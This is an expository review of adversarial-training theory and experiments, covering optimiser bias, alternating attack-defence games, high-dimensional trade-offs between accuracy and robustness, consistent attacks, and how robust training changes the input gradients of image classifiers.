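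The solution that training reaches also depends on how the weights are parameterized. Suppose each weight is the difference of two squares, wᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ², and gradient descent updates a and b instead of w. The model is still a linear classifier, but the smallest value of aᵢ² + bᵢ² that produces a given wᵢ is |wᵢ|, so minimizing the ℓ2 norm of the parameters also minimizes the ℓ1 norm of w. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that adversarial training of this model approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest ℓ2 norm of the parameters, though that point may not be the minimum.

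In their simulations with ℓ∞ attacks, the mismatch between gradient descent and the attack widened the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy. When both the inputs and the true weights had many nonzero entries, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well without an adversary. Under adversarial training with few examples, however, the gap was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. Coordinate descent lost its advantage when the true weights had many nonzero entries and the inputs had few.

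In 2024, Tsilivis and colleagues also compared gradient descent with sign gradient descent on neural networks. Sign gradient descent gave 4.1 percentage points higher robust test accuracy in networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell handwritten 2s from 7s with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, but gradient descent did better in convolutional networks.

Many practitioners use adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step according to its past gradients. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam had not approached the ℓ2 maximum-margin direction after two million passes over the data.

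### When the adversary and the learner take turns

Gradient-based adversarial training recomputes the attack after each small update to the classifier. In a different procedure, the adversary finds its best attack on the current classifier, the learner finds the best classifier for the attacked examples, and the two steps repeat.

Alternating between attacking the classifier and refitting it to only the latest attacked example can fail even when a robust classifier exists. With y·x = (2, 1) and an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5, attacking a classifier with two positive weights moves y·x to (0.5, −0.5). The maximum-margin classifier for that point has weights along (1, −1). Attacking this new classifier moves the original y·x to (0.5, 2.5), and refitting gives weights along (1, 5). Both weights are positive again, so the cycle repeats. Each of these two classifiers misclassifies the example under attack,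 although a classifier with weights (1, 0) would still classify it correctly. Fitting a maximum-margin classifier to both attacked examples together gives weights along (1, 0).

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proved a similar failure without assuming separable data. The learner minimises the average hinge loss plus an ℓ2 penalty. Given the label, the features are independent with means ±μᵢ, but they need not be Gaussian.

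If the ℓ∞ budget is larger than |μᵢ|, the attack can reverse feature i's link to the label, so a positive weight in one round becomes zero or negative in the next, and vice versa. If there are enough such features and the penalty is strong enough, the learner keeps using them and the weights never converge.

The game does have an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. At this equilibrium, the adversary shifts each fragile feature just far enough to make its mean zero, instead of using the full budget, and the learner gives the feature no weight. Balcan and colleagues showed that minimising the closed-form worst-case loss also gives these features zero weight.

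The experiment compared alternating training with minimising the closed-form loss, on data with one feature that matches the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features with mean 0.01. The attack budget was 0.02. When the weights on the weak features are positive, the attack moves the features' means to −0.01. When the weights are negative, it moves the means to 0.03, which produces larger positive weights in the next round. Alternating training reached 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while minimising the closed-form loss gave 70% on both.

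On handwritten 0s and 1s with a budget of 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds of five gradient steps each was about 20% with alternating training and 80% with the closed-form loss. With only one step per round, the two methods performed similarly, as expected, because a single step on freshly attacked examples is also a gradient step on the closed-form loss. The accuracy of alternating training fell by 10 percentage points with a second step and by almost 20 with a third.

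## What do limited data in high dimension change, and what does robustness cost in accuracy?

Weights estimated from a finite sample differ from the weights that unlimited data would give. When the number of examples n and the number of input entries d are both large, the size of this difference depends mainly on the ratio n/d. Theorists therefore often let n and d grow together with n/d fixed. The sampling error then remains, but its overall effect becomes predictable.

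Suppose the d entries of each input x are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and the label y is the sign of u·x, where the teacher u is a fixed unit vector. A simple estimate of u is the average of yx over the n training examples, and training with a large ℓ2 budget approaches the direction of this average. The average has a component of about √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 along u. In each direction perpendicular to u, sampling adds noise with mean zero and variance 1/n, so the total noise has length about √(d/n).

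With n = d, this length is 1, so the angle between the estimate and the teacher is 51°. It falls to 22° with n = 10d and to 7° with n = 100d.

The random weights carry no information about the label, but an adversary can use them. With n = d, an ℓ2 attack can lower the score by 1.28ε, compared with 0.80ε if the random weights were zero. The average of y·f(x) on new inputs is 0.64 in both cases.

### Standard error and boundary error

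A classifier's robust error, which is one minus its robust accuracy, is the sum of its standard error and its boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack but wrong under one.

If the labels contain no noise, the standard error is the angle between w and the teacher divided by π. In the plane that contains both vectors, the teacher and the classifier each have a dividing line through the origin, and they disagree in the two wedges between these lines. The inputs, projected onto this plane, are spread evenly over all directions, so an angle of 30° gives two 30° wedges and a standard error of 60/360, or 16.7%. If the features have unequal variances, the same rule holds once each feature is rescaled to have variance 1.

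The table shows both parts for an ℓ2 budget of 0.2.

| Angle to the teacher | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 30° | 16.7% | 9.0% | 25.7% |
| 60° | 33.3% | 8.3% | 41.6% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 7.9% | 57.9% |

Better alignment with the teacher raises the boundary error. About 16% of inputs lie within 0.2 of the decision boundary, whatever its direction, and the attack can flip the classifier's prediction on all of them. These inputs count towards the boundary error only if the classifier gets them right without the attack. A perfectly aligned classifier gets all of them right, while a badly aligned one gets many wrong, and those count towards its standard error instead.

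The robust error still falls as alignment improves. An input of class +1 stays correctly classified under attack if its score, divided by the length of w, exceeds ε. The probability that an input meets this condition and has positive u·x rises with the correlation between its score and u·x. Accuracy and robustness can conflict in this model only if the amount by which the attack can change the score depends on the direction of w as well as its length.

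### The block feature model

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, built a model in which the reach does depend on direction. A teacher determines the labels, possibly with some noise, and three matrices describe the rest:

- The data matrix Σ is the covariance of the inputs.
- The attack matrix A sets how far the adversary can move each feature. It may make any change δ for which √(δᵀA⁻¹δ) is at most ε, so it can lower the score by up to ε√(wᵀAw).
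- The defence matrix D plays the same role for the changes used in adversarial training, which has its own budget.

The features form blocks, and all features in a block have the same variance and the same entries in A and D. As before, features with larger variance are more robust.

As n and d grow at a fixed ratio, the standard and boundary errors approach values that Tanner and colleagues compute by solving eight equations in eight unknowns. The unknowns include the overlap between w and the teacher, and the norm of w that determines the strength of the training attack. Simulations with 1,000 features already agreed well with the computed values.

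When all the features are of one type, any advantage of adversarial training over standard training vanishes as n/d grows. For any training budget, the two methods' standard and robust errors differ by at most a constant times d/n. This is because the teacher is the only special direction in the problem, and both methods find it with enough data.

With several types of feature, the two methods approach different directions. For unlimited data, the optimality condition gives

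w ∝ (Σ + cD)⁻¹Σu

where c grows with the training budget. This is the ridge form derived earlier for two Gaussian classes, with D in place of the identity matrix, because in this model the difference between the class means points along Σu. Each feature's weight is the teacher's weight multiplied by v/(v + cD), where v is the feature's variance and D its entry in the defence matrix. A uniform defence therefore shrinks the weights of low-variance features most.

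Suppose half of the features have variance 5 and the other half have variance 0.2, the teacher weights them all equally, and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of 0.2.

| Weights on the low-variance features | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher's | 0% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 40% smaller | 2.5% | 6.0% | 8.5% |
| Zero | 6.3% | 4.2% | 10.5% |

A classifier that uses the teacher's direction makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but it is not the most robust. Some shrinkage of the feature weights reduces errors under attack, but removing the features altogether causes more errors than it prevents.

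In simulations by Tanner and colleagues, concentrating the defence on the fragile block lowered the boundary error and raised the standard error, while the robust error could rise or fall. They also derived a condition under which shifting protection between the blocks reduces the robust error. This condition always holds when the attack budget is small enough. They recommend a uniform defence, which acts mainly on the fragile features even if nobody has identified them.

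### Directions that cost nothing to defend

Robustness conflicts with accuracy only in directions that matter for the label. In directions perpendicular to the teacher, the ideal weights are zero and only sampling noise makes them nonzero, so defending against an attack concentrated there need not reduce accuracy. Suppose the teacher is (1, 0), the estimate w is (1, 0.1), and the adversary can change only the second coordinate of the input, by up to 10. The adversary can then shift the score by up to 1. Setting the second weight to zero prevents this shift and also aligns w with the teacher.

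Tanner and colleagues found this pattern in their equations with n = 100d. When the training and test attacks both focused on directions perpendicular to the teacher, a large enough training budget reduced the boundary error to zero. When the attacks focused on the teacher's direction, one training budget minimised the robust error, so practitioners would have to tune it.

For small training budgets, adversarial training acts like standard training with two penalties, one proportional to √(wᵀDw) and the other to wᵀDw. With the logistic loss, the first penalty is the small-budget approximation given earlier. The second comes from the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ε²N²s(1 − s), where N is the dual norm of w and s is the probability of the wrong class. The first penalty is proportional to a Euclidean length, so it doesn't favour sparse weights.

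Ordinary weight decay does not reproduce the whole effect. Tanner and colleagues found that the result depended on the training budget even when they tuned an ℓ2 penalty for the lowest standard error. Training with the two explicit penalties gave error curves similar to those from adversarial training but was less stable numerically.

They also tested linear classifiers on two image datasets, after converting the images to principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns ordered by variance. The tasks were to separate two CIFAR-10 classes using 2,500 components, and odd-numbered from even-numbered clothing classes in FashionMNIST using 500. After standard training, they divided the components into robust and non-robust groups and attacked one group at a time.

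| Attack on | CIFAR-10 error | FashionMNIST error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.25% | 3.96% |
| Robust components | 22.30% | 4.27% |
| Non-robust components | 26.45% | 5.95% |
| All components | 26.45% | 6.35% |

The non-robust components account for almost all of the damage. However, Tanner and colleagues chose the cut-off between the groups by hand to get this result, so it shows that such a division exists, but not that it can be found using their robustness measure alone.

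They then trained adversarially with three defences. On CIFAR-10, the standard error was 19.5% with a uniform defence, 19.65% with more protection for low-variance components, and 22.1% with more protection for high-variance ones. On FashionMNIST, it was about 3.9% with all three. Defending the fragile components lowered the standard error on CIFAR-10, whereas the model with unlimited data predicts a rise. Limited data may explain the difference, because the defence also suppresses sampling noise in those components.

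### Which norm to penalise when data are scarce

Adversarial training already contains the dual norm of the attack, but practitioners often also add an explicit penalty. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) asked which norm this penalty should use. They derived exact errors for inputs with equal, independent Gaussian noise in every coordinate, and tuned the strength of each penalty separately.

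Under ℓ∞ attacks, an ℓ1 penalty gave lower robust error than an ℓ2 penalty when n/d was small and the attack budget was large. The advantage came from the boundary error. As n/d approached zero, this error vanished with the ℓ1 penalty but not with ℓ2 or ℓ3 penalties.

An ℓ∞ adversary can do more damage when the weight is spread over many features, as in the earlier example with 784 pixels. With very few examples, no classifier aligns well with the teacher, so using few features sacrifices little accuracy and removes most of the attack's effect. With more data, an accurate classifier needs many features if the teacher uses many, so the ℓ1 penalty reduces accuracy more.

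For n = d, Vilucchio and colleagues compared penalties of the form ‖w‖ᵣ raised to the power r. The best r was 2 without an attack and moved smoothly towards 1 as the ℓ∞ budget grew. At intermediate budgets, a value between 1 and 2 did better than both the ℓ₁ and squared ℓ₂ penalties.

For attacks that can change some features more than others, a penalty in the dual norm again gave the lowest robust error, and its advantage grew with the attack budget. A bound on the gap between training and test error supports this result. The bound has one term for standard learning and another equal to ε/(2√n) times the largest dual norm that the penalty allows. A dual-norm penalty limits that norm directly, while an ℓ2 penalty can leave it large.

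### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

In the first table, the perfectly aligned classifier has a robust error of 15.9%, although it agrees with the teacher on every input. The attack succeeds by moving inputs across the teacher's boundary, which changes their true labels. The classifier then labels the changed inputs correctly, but these answers count as errors.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate such cases from genuine failures. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's prediction but not the teacher's score, and inconsistent if it changes that score. Preserving the score is a stricter condition than preserving the label, since the score can change without changing sign. The error under consistent attacks is therefore a lower bound on the error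 under label-preserving attacks, and the usual robust error is an upper bound.

For a linear teacher u, a consistent change δ must satisfy u·δ = 0. A consistent attack on the input x exists if and only if

ε · min over t of ‖w − t·u‖∗ ≥ |w·x|

Because u·δ is zero, subtracting a multiple of u from w doesn't change w·δ, so the adversary can exploit only what remains of w. Without the restriction on δ, the left side would be ε‖w‖∗. If u = (1, 0) and w = (1, 0.5), an unrestricted ℓ∞ attack can move the score by 1.5ε, but a consistent attack can move it by only 0.5ε.

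Under ℓ2 attacks, the minimum is the length of the part of w perpendicular to the teacher, so a consistent attack with budget ε does as much damage as an unrestricted one with budget ε times the sine of the angle between w and u. As the angle increases from 0° to 30°, 60° and 90° in the first table, the boundary error from consistent attacks rises from 0% to 4.3%, 7.1% and 7.9%, while the ordinary boundary error falls. In this example, the apparent conflict between alignment and boundary error comes entirely from attacks that are not consistent.

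More data therefore helps against consistent attacks by reducing both the standard error and the part of w that the adversary can use. In calculations by Vilucchio and colleagues, the error under consistent attacks fell faster with n/d than the usual robust error did. If the teacher's weights come from a continuous distribution, the error under consistent attacks does not reach zero at any fixed n/d, because even the best possible estimator remains slightly misaligned with those weights.

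If the ℓ2 budget is a fixed fraction of the input's typical length, which grows as √d, then any misalignment, however slight, makes the share of inputs with a consistent attack approach 100% as d grows. Vilucchio and colleagues shrink the budget relative to the input's length as d grows, because the attack would otherwise flip nearly every prediction.

They also examined overparameterisation, which here means using more features than the data require. In their model, the label depends on d hidden variables, and the classifier sees p features, each a noisy copy of a hidden variable or pure noise. The adversary changes the hidden variables, so it cannot exploit weights on pure-noise features, but those weights still increase the spread of the scores.

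The effect of adding features depends on the error measure and on the range of p/n. Over the moderate range that Vilucchio and colleagues plotted, adding features lowered the total error under consistent attacks, while the boundary error from these attacks stayed roughly constant or rose slightly. Both trends reverse as p/n grows without limit. The classifier's alignment with the teacher then tends to zero, so it makes more ordinary mistakes and leaves fewer correct predictions for an attack to flip. They suggest that this reversal may help explain why experiments disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable.

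### Exact trade-off curves in regression

In regression, a cost in accuracy appears even with one type of feature. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, studied targets of the form y = u·x + noise, where the inputs have independent Gaussian entries with variance 1 and the noise has variance σ². Apart from a common scaling factor, the expected squared error of a weight vector w is

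R = σ² + ‖w − u‖²

and under ℓ2 attacks it is

R + ε²‖w‖² + 2√(2/π)·ε‖w‖√R

The extra terms come from the worst-case squared error derived earlier. The prediction error is Gaussian with variance R, so its average absolute value is √(2/π)·√R.

No weight vector minimises both the standard error and the error under attack. Javanmard and colleagues proved that every best compromise is the true vector u scaled down to u/(1 + γ), with γ ≥ 0. If u has length 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, halving the weights raises the standard error from 1 to 1.25 and lowers the error under attack from 2.05 to 1.76, close to its minimum.

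In regression, shortening w makes predictions less sensitive to the input but also too small on average. In classification, shortening w changes no prediction, so this trade-off disappears. Tanner and colleagues state that their result for one feature type covers the setting of Javanmard and colleagues, but this can hold only for the input distribution and attack type, because the regression trade-off persists with unlimited data.

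Classification can still involve a trade-off between accuracy and robustness when the direction of w matters, as in the block model. *Tradeoffs in adversarial training* (Mehrabi, 2021) also reports a trade-off for two Gaussian classes with unlimited data, when the adversary shifts the whole data distribution.

Javanmard and colleagues computed the standard and robust errors that adversarial training produces on finite data as its budget varies. These errors form a curve that approaches the best possible tradeoff as the number of examples per weight grows. With fewer examples than weights, adversarial training lowered the standard error as well, because shrinking the weights also reduced the effect of sampling noise. With many examples per weight, sampling noise had little effect to reduce, and adversarial training raised the standard error.

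## How do the input gradients of deep networks change under adversarial training?

The input gradient of a deep network varies between inputs, and no single mean-difference direction separates its classes. To measure how adversarial training changes the gradient, researchers therefore have to choose a reference to compare it with for each image. They have used the image itself, the nearest example of another class, the pixels that predict the label, and the direction in which the image becomes more probable. A gradient can become more aligned with one of these references while staying almost perpendicular to another.

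The first evidence came from Tsipras and colleagues, who displayed the gradient of the loss as an image in 2018. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks showed structures from the input photograph. Researchers now call a gradient perceptually aligned if, shown as an image, it resembles features that a person would associate with the class.

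In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar and colleagues used the input gradient to change an image over many steps, raising the network's score for a chosen class. With an adversarially trained network, this produced images that resembled the chosen class, whereas a standard network usually gives a grainy version of the original image.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect under randomised smoothing. This method averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input, which guarantees a constant prediction within some ℓ2 distance. They smoothed a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and changed ImageNet photographs towards a target class by up to 40 in ℓ2, or roughly 0.1 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The results looked like the target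 class but often weren't coherent overall, as in a picture of several overlapping solar dishes. With more smoothing noise, the changes tended to form a single object instead of scattered features. The evidence is visual, with no numerical measure.

The linear theory predicts a similar effect because, for two Gaussian classes, added noise changes the best direction in the same way as an ℓ2 adversary.

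Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju pointed out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) that researchers use the term "perceptually aligned gradients" both for single gradients that highlight relevant features and for long series of gradient steps that generate images. The measurements below concern single gradients and date from 2019 to 2023.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compares larger pretrained models with versions trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. The models are CLIP, which links images to text, and DINO, which learns from images alone. When judging which of two images is more similar to a third, the robust versions matched people's choices more often, both with and without an attack. This test compares the models' internal representations of images rather than their input gradients.

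### The image as the reference

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, compared the gradient with the image itself. Their measure is

α(x) = |x·∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

where ∇f(x) is the input gradient at x and lengths are in ℓ2. They call α(x) the alignment, but it equals the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and the gradient, so it can exceed 1.

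For a linear classifier with no bias, the score is f(x) = w·x and its input gradient is w. The alignment α(x) = |x·∇f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ is therefore |f(x)|/‖w‖, which is the ℓ2 distance from x to the decision boundary. For w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), the alignment and the distance are both 2. Of two such classifiers, the one with the larger margin at x has the gradient that is more closely aligned with x.

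The distance to the boundary and α(x) differ when the boundary does not pass through the origin. With b = −5, the distance in the example falls to 1 while α(x) stays at 2. Changing how the pixels are coded can also change α(x). Subtracting 1 from both inputs and setting the bias to 7 leaves every prediction and the original distance of 2 unchanged, but lowers α(x) to 0.6.

Many networks apply the function max(0, z), known as ReLU, between layers. If such a network has no biases, doubling the input doubles every score, and the score equals x·∇f(x), as in the linear case. Biases add a second term:

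f(x) = x·∇f(x) + β(x)

β(x) is constant within each region where the network is linear. Etmann and colleagues also used the linear formula to estimate the distance to the boundary, dividing the difference between two classes' scores by the length of that difference's gradient. This linearised distance equals the α(x) calculated from the same difference if the network has no biases, and can exceed it by at most |β(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ if it does.

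To test the relation, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and fine-tuned seven on ImageNet. They made the networks robust by penalizing the length of the loss gradient, not by adversarial training. They then attacked 1,000 images per network.

The median α(x) rose with the median distance to the boundary on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, α(x) and the linearised distance were strongly correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. In the ImageNet network, x·∇f(x) was negative about as often as it was positive, so the gradient of the predicted class pointed away from the image about half the time. α(x) takes the absolute value of x·∇f(x) and so doesn't distinguish the two signs. A larger median α(x) in this network therefore shows only that the values of x·∇f(x), divided by the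 gradient's length, are more spread out.

The relation was strongest where the networks behaved most like linear classifiers without a bias. On ImageNet, as robustness increased, the typical size of x·∇f(x) grew from about 40% to almost 100% of the typical score difference between the predicted class and its nearest rival. (The paper's sentence giving these percentages says MNIST, but the surrounding text and the plot show that they belong to ImageNet.) On MNIST, this share was close to 100% until the median linearised distance reached about 2.4, then dropped below 50%, and α(x) stopped rising at about the same point.

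### The nearest example of another class

Ilyas and colleagues' theorem on alignment with the mean difference applies only to two-class linear classifiers. In *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020) considered a single direction unlikely to suit a network with a curved decision boundary. They instead used the smallest change that turns an image into an example of the nearest other class. They measured alignment as the cosine of the angle between this change and the gradient of the other class's score minus the true class's score.

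The linear case shows why this reference is useful. If x₊ and x₋ are correctly classified examples of the two classes, their ℓ2 margins add up to

w·(x₊ − x₋) / ‖w‖ = ‖x₊ − x₋‖ · cosine between w and x₊ − x₋

The bias cancels, unlike in the comparison with the image itself. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues proved the same relation for networks that are linear around both points.

If misclassified points count as having negative margins, averaging the formula over two equally common classes with means ±μ gives an average margin of ‖μ‖ times the cosine between w and μ. For given class means, a linear classifier's average ℓ2 margin therefore depends only on how well w aligns with the difference between the means. Robust accuracy also depends on how much the margins vary, so the best-aligned direction may not be the most robust.

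A synthetic data set from Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues shows why a network may need a different reference direction at each point. The two classes lie on concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Both class means are at the centre, so the mean difference is zero, but the smallest edit that moves a point to the other class is a step of 0.3 along the radius. The formula predicts an average margin of 0.15 times the alignment. The researchers compared this with the ℓ2 budget at which half the test points were misclassified. That budget was 0.099 for standard networks, with an alignment of 0.659, and 0.126 after adversarial training, with an alignment of 0.851. Dividing each budget by its alignment gives 0.150 and 0.148, close to the predicted 0.15.

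The smallest edit is unknown for real images, so it was estimated with generative networks. On synthetic images, where the true edits are known, the estimated edits had a cosine of 0.89 with them under one method and 0.66 under the other, which was used for the ten-class image sets. Errors in the estimated edits probably make the measured alignments too low. The table gives average cosines for standard training and for adversarial training with ℓ∞ attacks.

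| Data | Class-changing edit, standard | Class-changing edit, adversarial | Image itself, standard | Image itself, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric spheres | 0.659 | 0.851 | 0.659 | 0.851 |
| Synthetic squares | 0.026 | 0.222 | 0.022 | 0.151 |
| Handwritten 3s and 5s | 0.171 | 0.345 | 0.013 | 0.040 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.016 | 0.081 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| MNIST, all digits | 0.075 | 0.181 | 0.038 | 0.043 |
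| CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.031 |

Adversarial training raised both measures on all six data sets, but on CIFAR-10 the gradient remained almost perpendicular to both references (a cosine of 0.041 corresponds to an angle of 87.7°). The comparison with the image uses the absolute value of the cosine, which would average about 0.014 for a random direction in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. The standard network's value was lower than this random average.

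A small cosine can still allow a useful margin, because images of different classes are far apart. Under the linear formula, if two images are an ℓ2 distance of 30 apart and the cosine is 0.04, their margins add up to 1.2. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 budget at which half the test images were misclassified rose from 0.23 to 0.77.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also varied the training budget and correlated each network's alignment with its robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. When they measured alignment with the class-changing edit, the correlation was 0.996 on CIFAR-10 and 0.897 on MNIST, but only 0.280 on the chest X-rays. When they measured alignment with the image, the correlations were 0.994, 0.185 and 0.656, respectively.

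### Which pixels have large gradients?

Many methods for explaining a network's predictions assume that pixels with large gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption with a procedure called DiffROAR:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the absolute size of their gradients.
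2. Make two copies of the data. In one, keep only the top k% of pixels in each image and set the rest to zero. In the other, keep only the bottom k%.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy on the bottom pixels from the accuracy on the top pixels.

A positive difference means that the pixels with large gradients carry more information about the label. Without retraining, the network might fail on masked images simply because they look unfamiliar.

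For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients predicted the label worse than those with the smallest. For smaller, fully connected standard networks, the difference was positive on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing it was no better than with random rankings for most values of k.

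After adversarial training with ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, the difference was mostly positive, and it grew with the attack budget on all four data sets. On the house-number data set with k = 10%, the difference was roughly 10 to 30 percentage points larger than after standard training. The test uses only the size of each gradient entry, so it doesn't show whether the sign is meaningful.

Researchers do not know in advance which pixels in a real photograph determine its label, so Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image contains a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless pattern, one above the other in random order. Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and removing the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the pattern, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients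 highlighted only the digit.

When the digit was always at the top, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues concluded that a standard network's gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images, and called this feature leakage. They proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting where the signal appears in one of several blocks of the input. In that setting, for a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient is equally large in every block that could contain the signal and zero in blocks that never do.

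A small example shows why robustness can remove the leakage. Each input has ten entries. One of the first five equals the label (+1 or −1), and the other nine are zero. Weighting the first five entries equally is optimal for a linear classifier. With weights of 1, its score on an input of class +1 is 1, and an ℓ∞ adversary lowers that score by 5ε, so the classifier fails when ε exceeds 0.2. Shah and colleagues adversarially trained a network at ε = 0.35, and its gradient highlighted only the entry that held the signal.

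A network can resist this attack by soft-thresholding each entry of the input by 0.35 before summing them. The adversary can reduce the signal from 1 to 0.65, which still contributes 0.30 after thresholding, while the changes to the other entries contribute nothing. On unperturbed inputs, the gradient of this sum is zero at every entry except the signal. In the linear theory, ℓ∞ training soft-thresholds the weights and so removes the same weak features from every input, whereas a network can remove different features from each image.

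Srinivas and colleagues also tested whether robust networks respond less to irrelevant parts of an image. They placed the letter A above or below each handwritten digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger.

### Sensitivity on and off the data manifold

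Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values. Srinivas and colleagues model them as lying on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. At each image, the gradient has one part along this surface and one perpendicular to it. Small changes along the surface produce other realistic images, while perpendicular changes do not.

They call a network relatively robust off the manifold if noise perpendicular to the manifold causes only a small share of its total response to random noise. They proved that, for very small noise, this share equals the share of the gradient's squared length that is perpendicular to the manifold. The proof uses the linear approximation f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)·u. If the noise u has variance σ² in every direction, the average squared response is σ²‖∇f(x)‖², and perpendicular noise contributes σ² times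 the squared length of the gradient's perpendicular part. For example, if the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 4 perpendicular to it, perpendicular noise causes 16/25 of the average squared response.

The experiments used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, estimated the 128 directions along the manifold at each image. Networks with little or no robust training responded more strongly to noise off the manifold than to noise along it. With more robust training, the response to off-manifold noise fell while the response to noise along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain point, the response along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. ℓ2 adversarial training, randomised smoothing and a gradient-norm penalty all produced this pattern.

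Srinivas and colleagues explain why robust training reduces a network's sensitivity more perpendicular to the data manifold than along it. Robust training discourages sensitivity in all directions, but the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so reducing it there raises the loss on the training images. Reducing sensitivity perpendicular to the manifold does not raise this loss, because the training data do not vary in those directions.

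Linear classifiers show the same asymmetry if their starting weights have a component perpendicular to the data. ℓ2 adversarial training shrinks this component, while standard training leaves it unchanged. If the weights start at zero, neither method creates such a component. The argument for deep networks is less complete, and Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

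Srinivas and colleagues then compared the input gradients with the gradient of the data's log density, which points in the direction that makes an image more probable. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, estimate this direction. They measured the similarity of the two gradients with LPIPS, a score that is based on another network's internal responses and closely matches human judgements of similarity.

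On both CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level of robustness and then fell. Networks near the peak were still accurate and were relatively robust off the manifold. Past the peak, accuracy fell too.

Under the linear theory for ℓ2 attacks, by contrast, a larger budget always brings the best direction closer to μ. The two results can differ because they compare gradients with different reference directions. Srinivas and colleagues use the log-density gradient in place of the gradient of the most accurate possible classifier. For two Gaussian classes, subtracting one class's log-density gradient from the other's gives 2Σ⁻¹μ, the Fisher direction. With unlimited data, standard training already finds this direction, and an ℓ2 adversary can only turn w away from it.

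If the log-density gradient is a good substitute, the rise in similarity at low robustness suggests that standard networks are sensitive in directions that do not help them classify. The tilted linear classifier is similar, because it gives weight to a useless coordinate with little variance. The useful but fragile coordinate in the Fisher example would not cause such a rise, because the most accurate classifier also uses it.

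### Does training for aligned gradients produce robustness?

Aligned gradients might be a side effect of robustness, or they might be enough to produce it. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) trained networks on unperturbed images with an extra loss term that rewards high cosine similarity between the input gradient of each class's score and a reference direction chosen for that class.

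The three simpler reference directions have the form r − x, where x is the image and r is a representative of the class. The representative was the class mean, an arbitrary image of the class, or the image's nearest neighbour in the class. The fourth reference came from a diffusion model. It is the log-density gradient for the class minus the one for images in general, which estimates the direction in which the class becomes more probable given the image.

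Ganz and colleagues tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. One of these attacks does not use gradients, which matters because training that alters the gradients could make gradient-based attacks fail. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 and for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network and training | No attack | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
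|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, aligned with an arbitrary image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| ResNet-18, aligned with the class mean | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-18, aligned with diffusion gradients | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Transformer, standard | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
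| Transformer, aligned with the class mean | 79.0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
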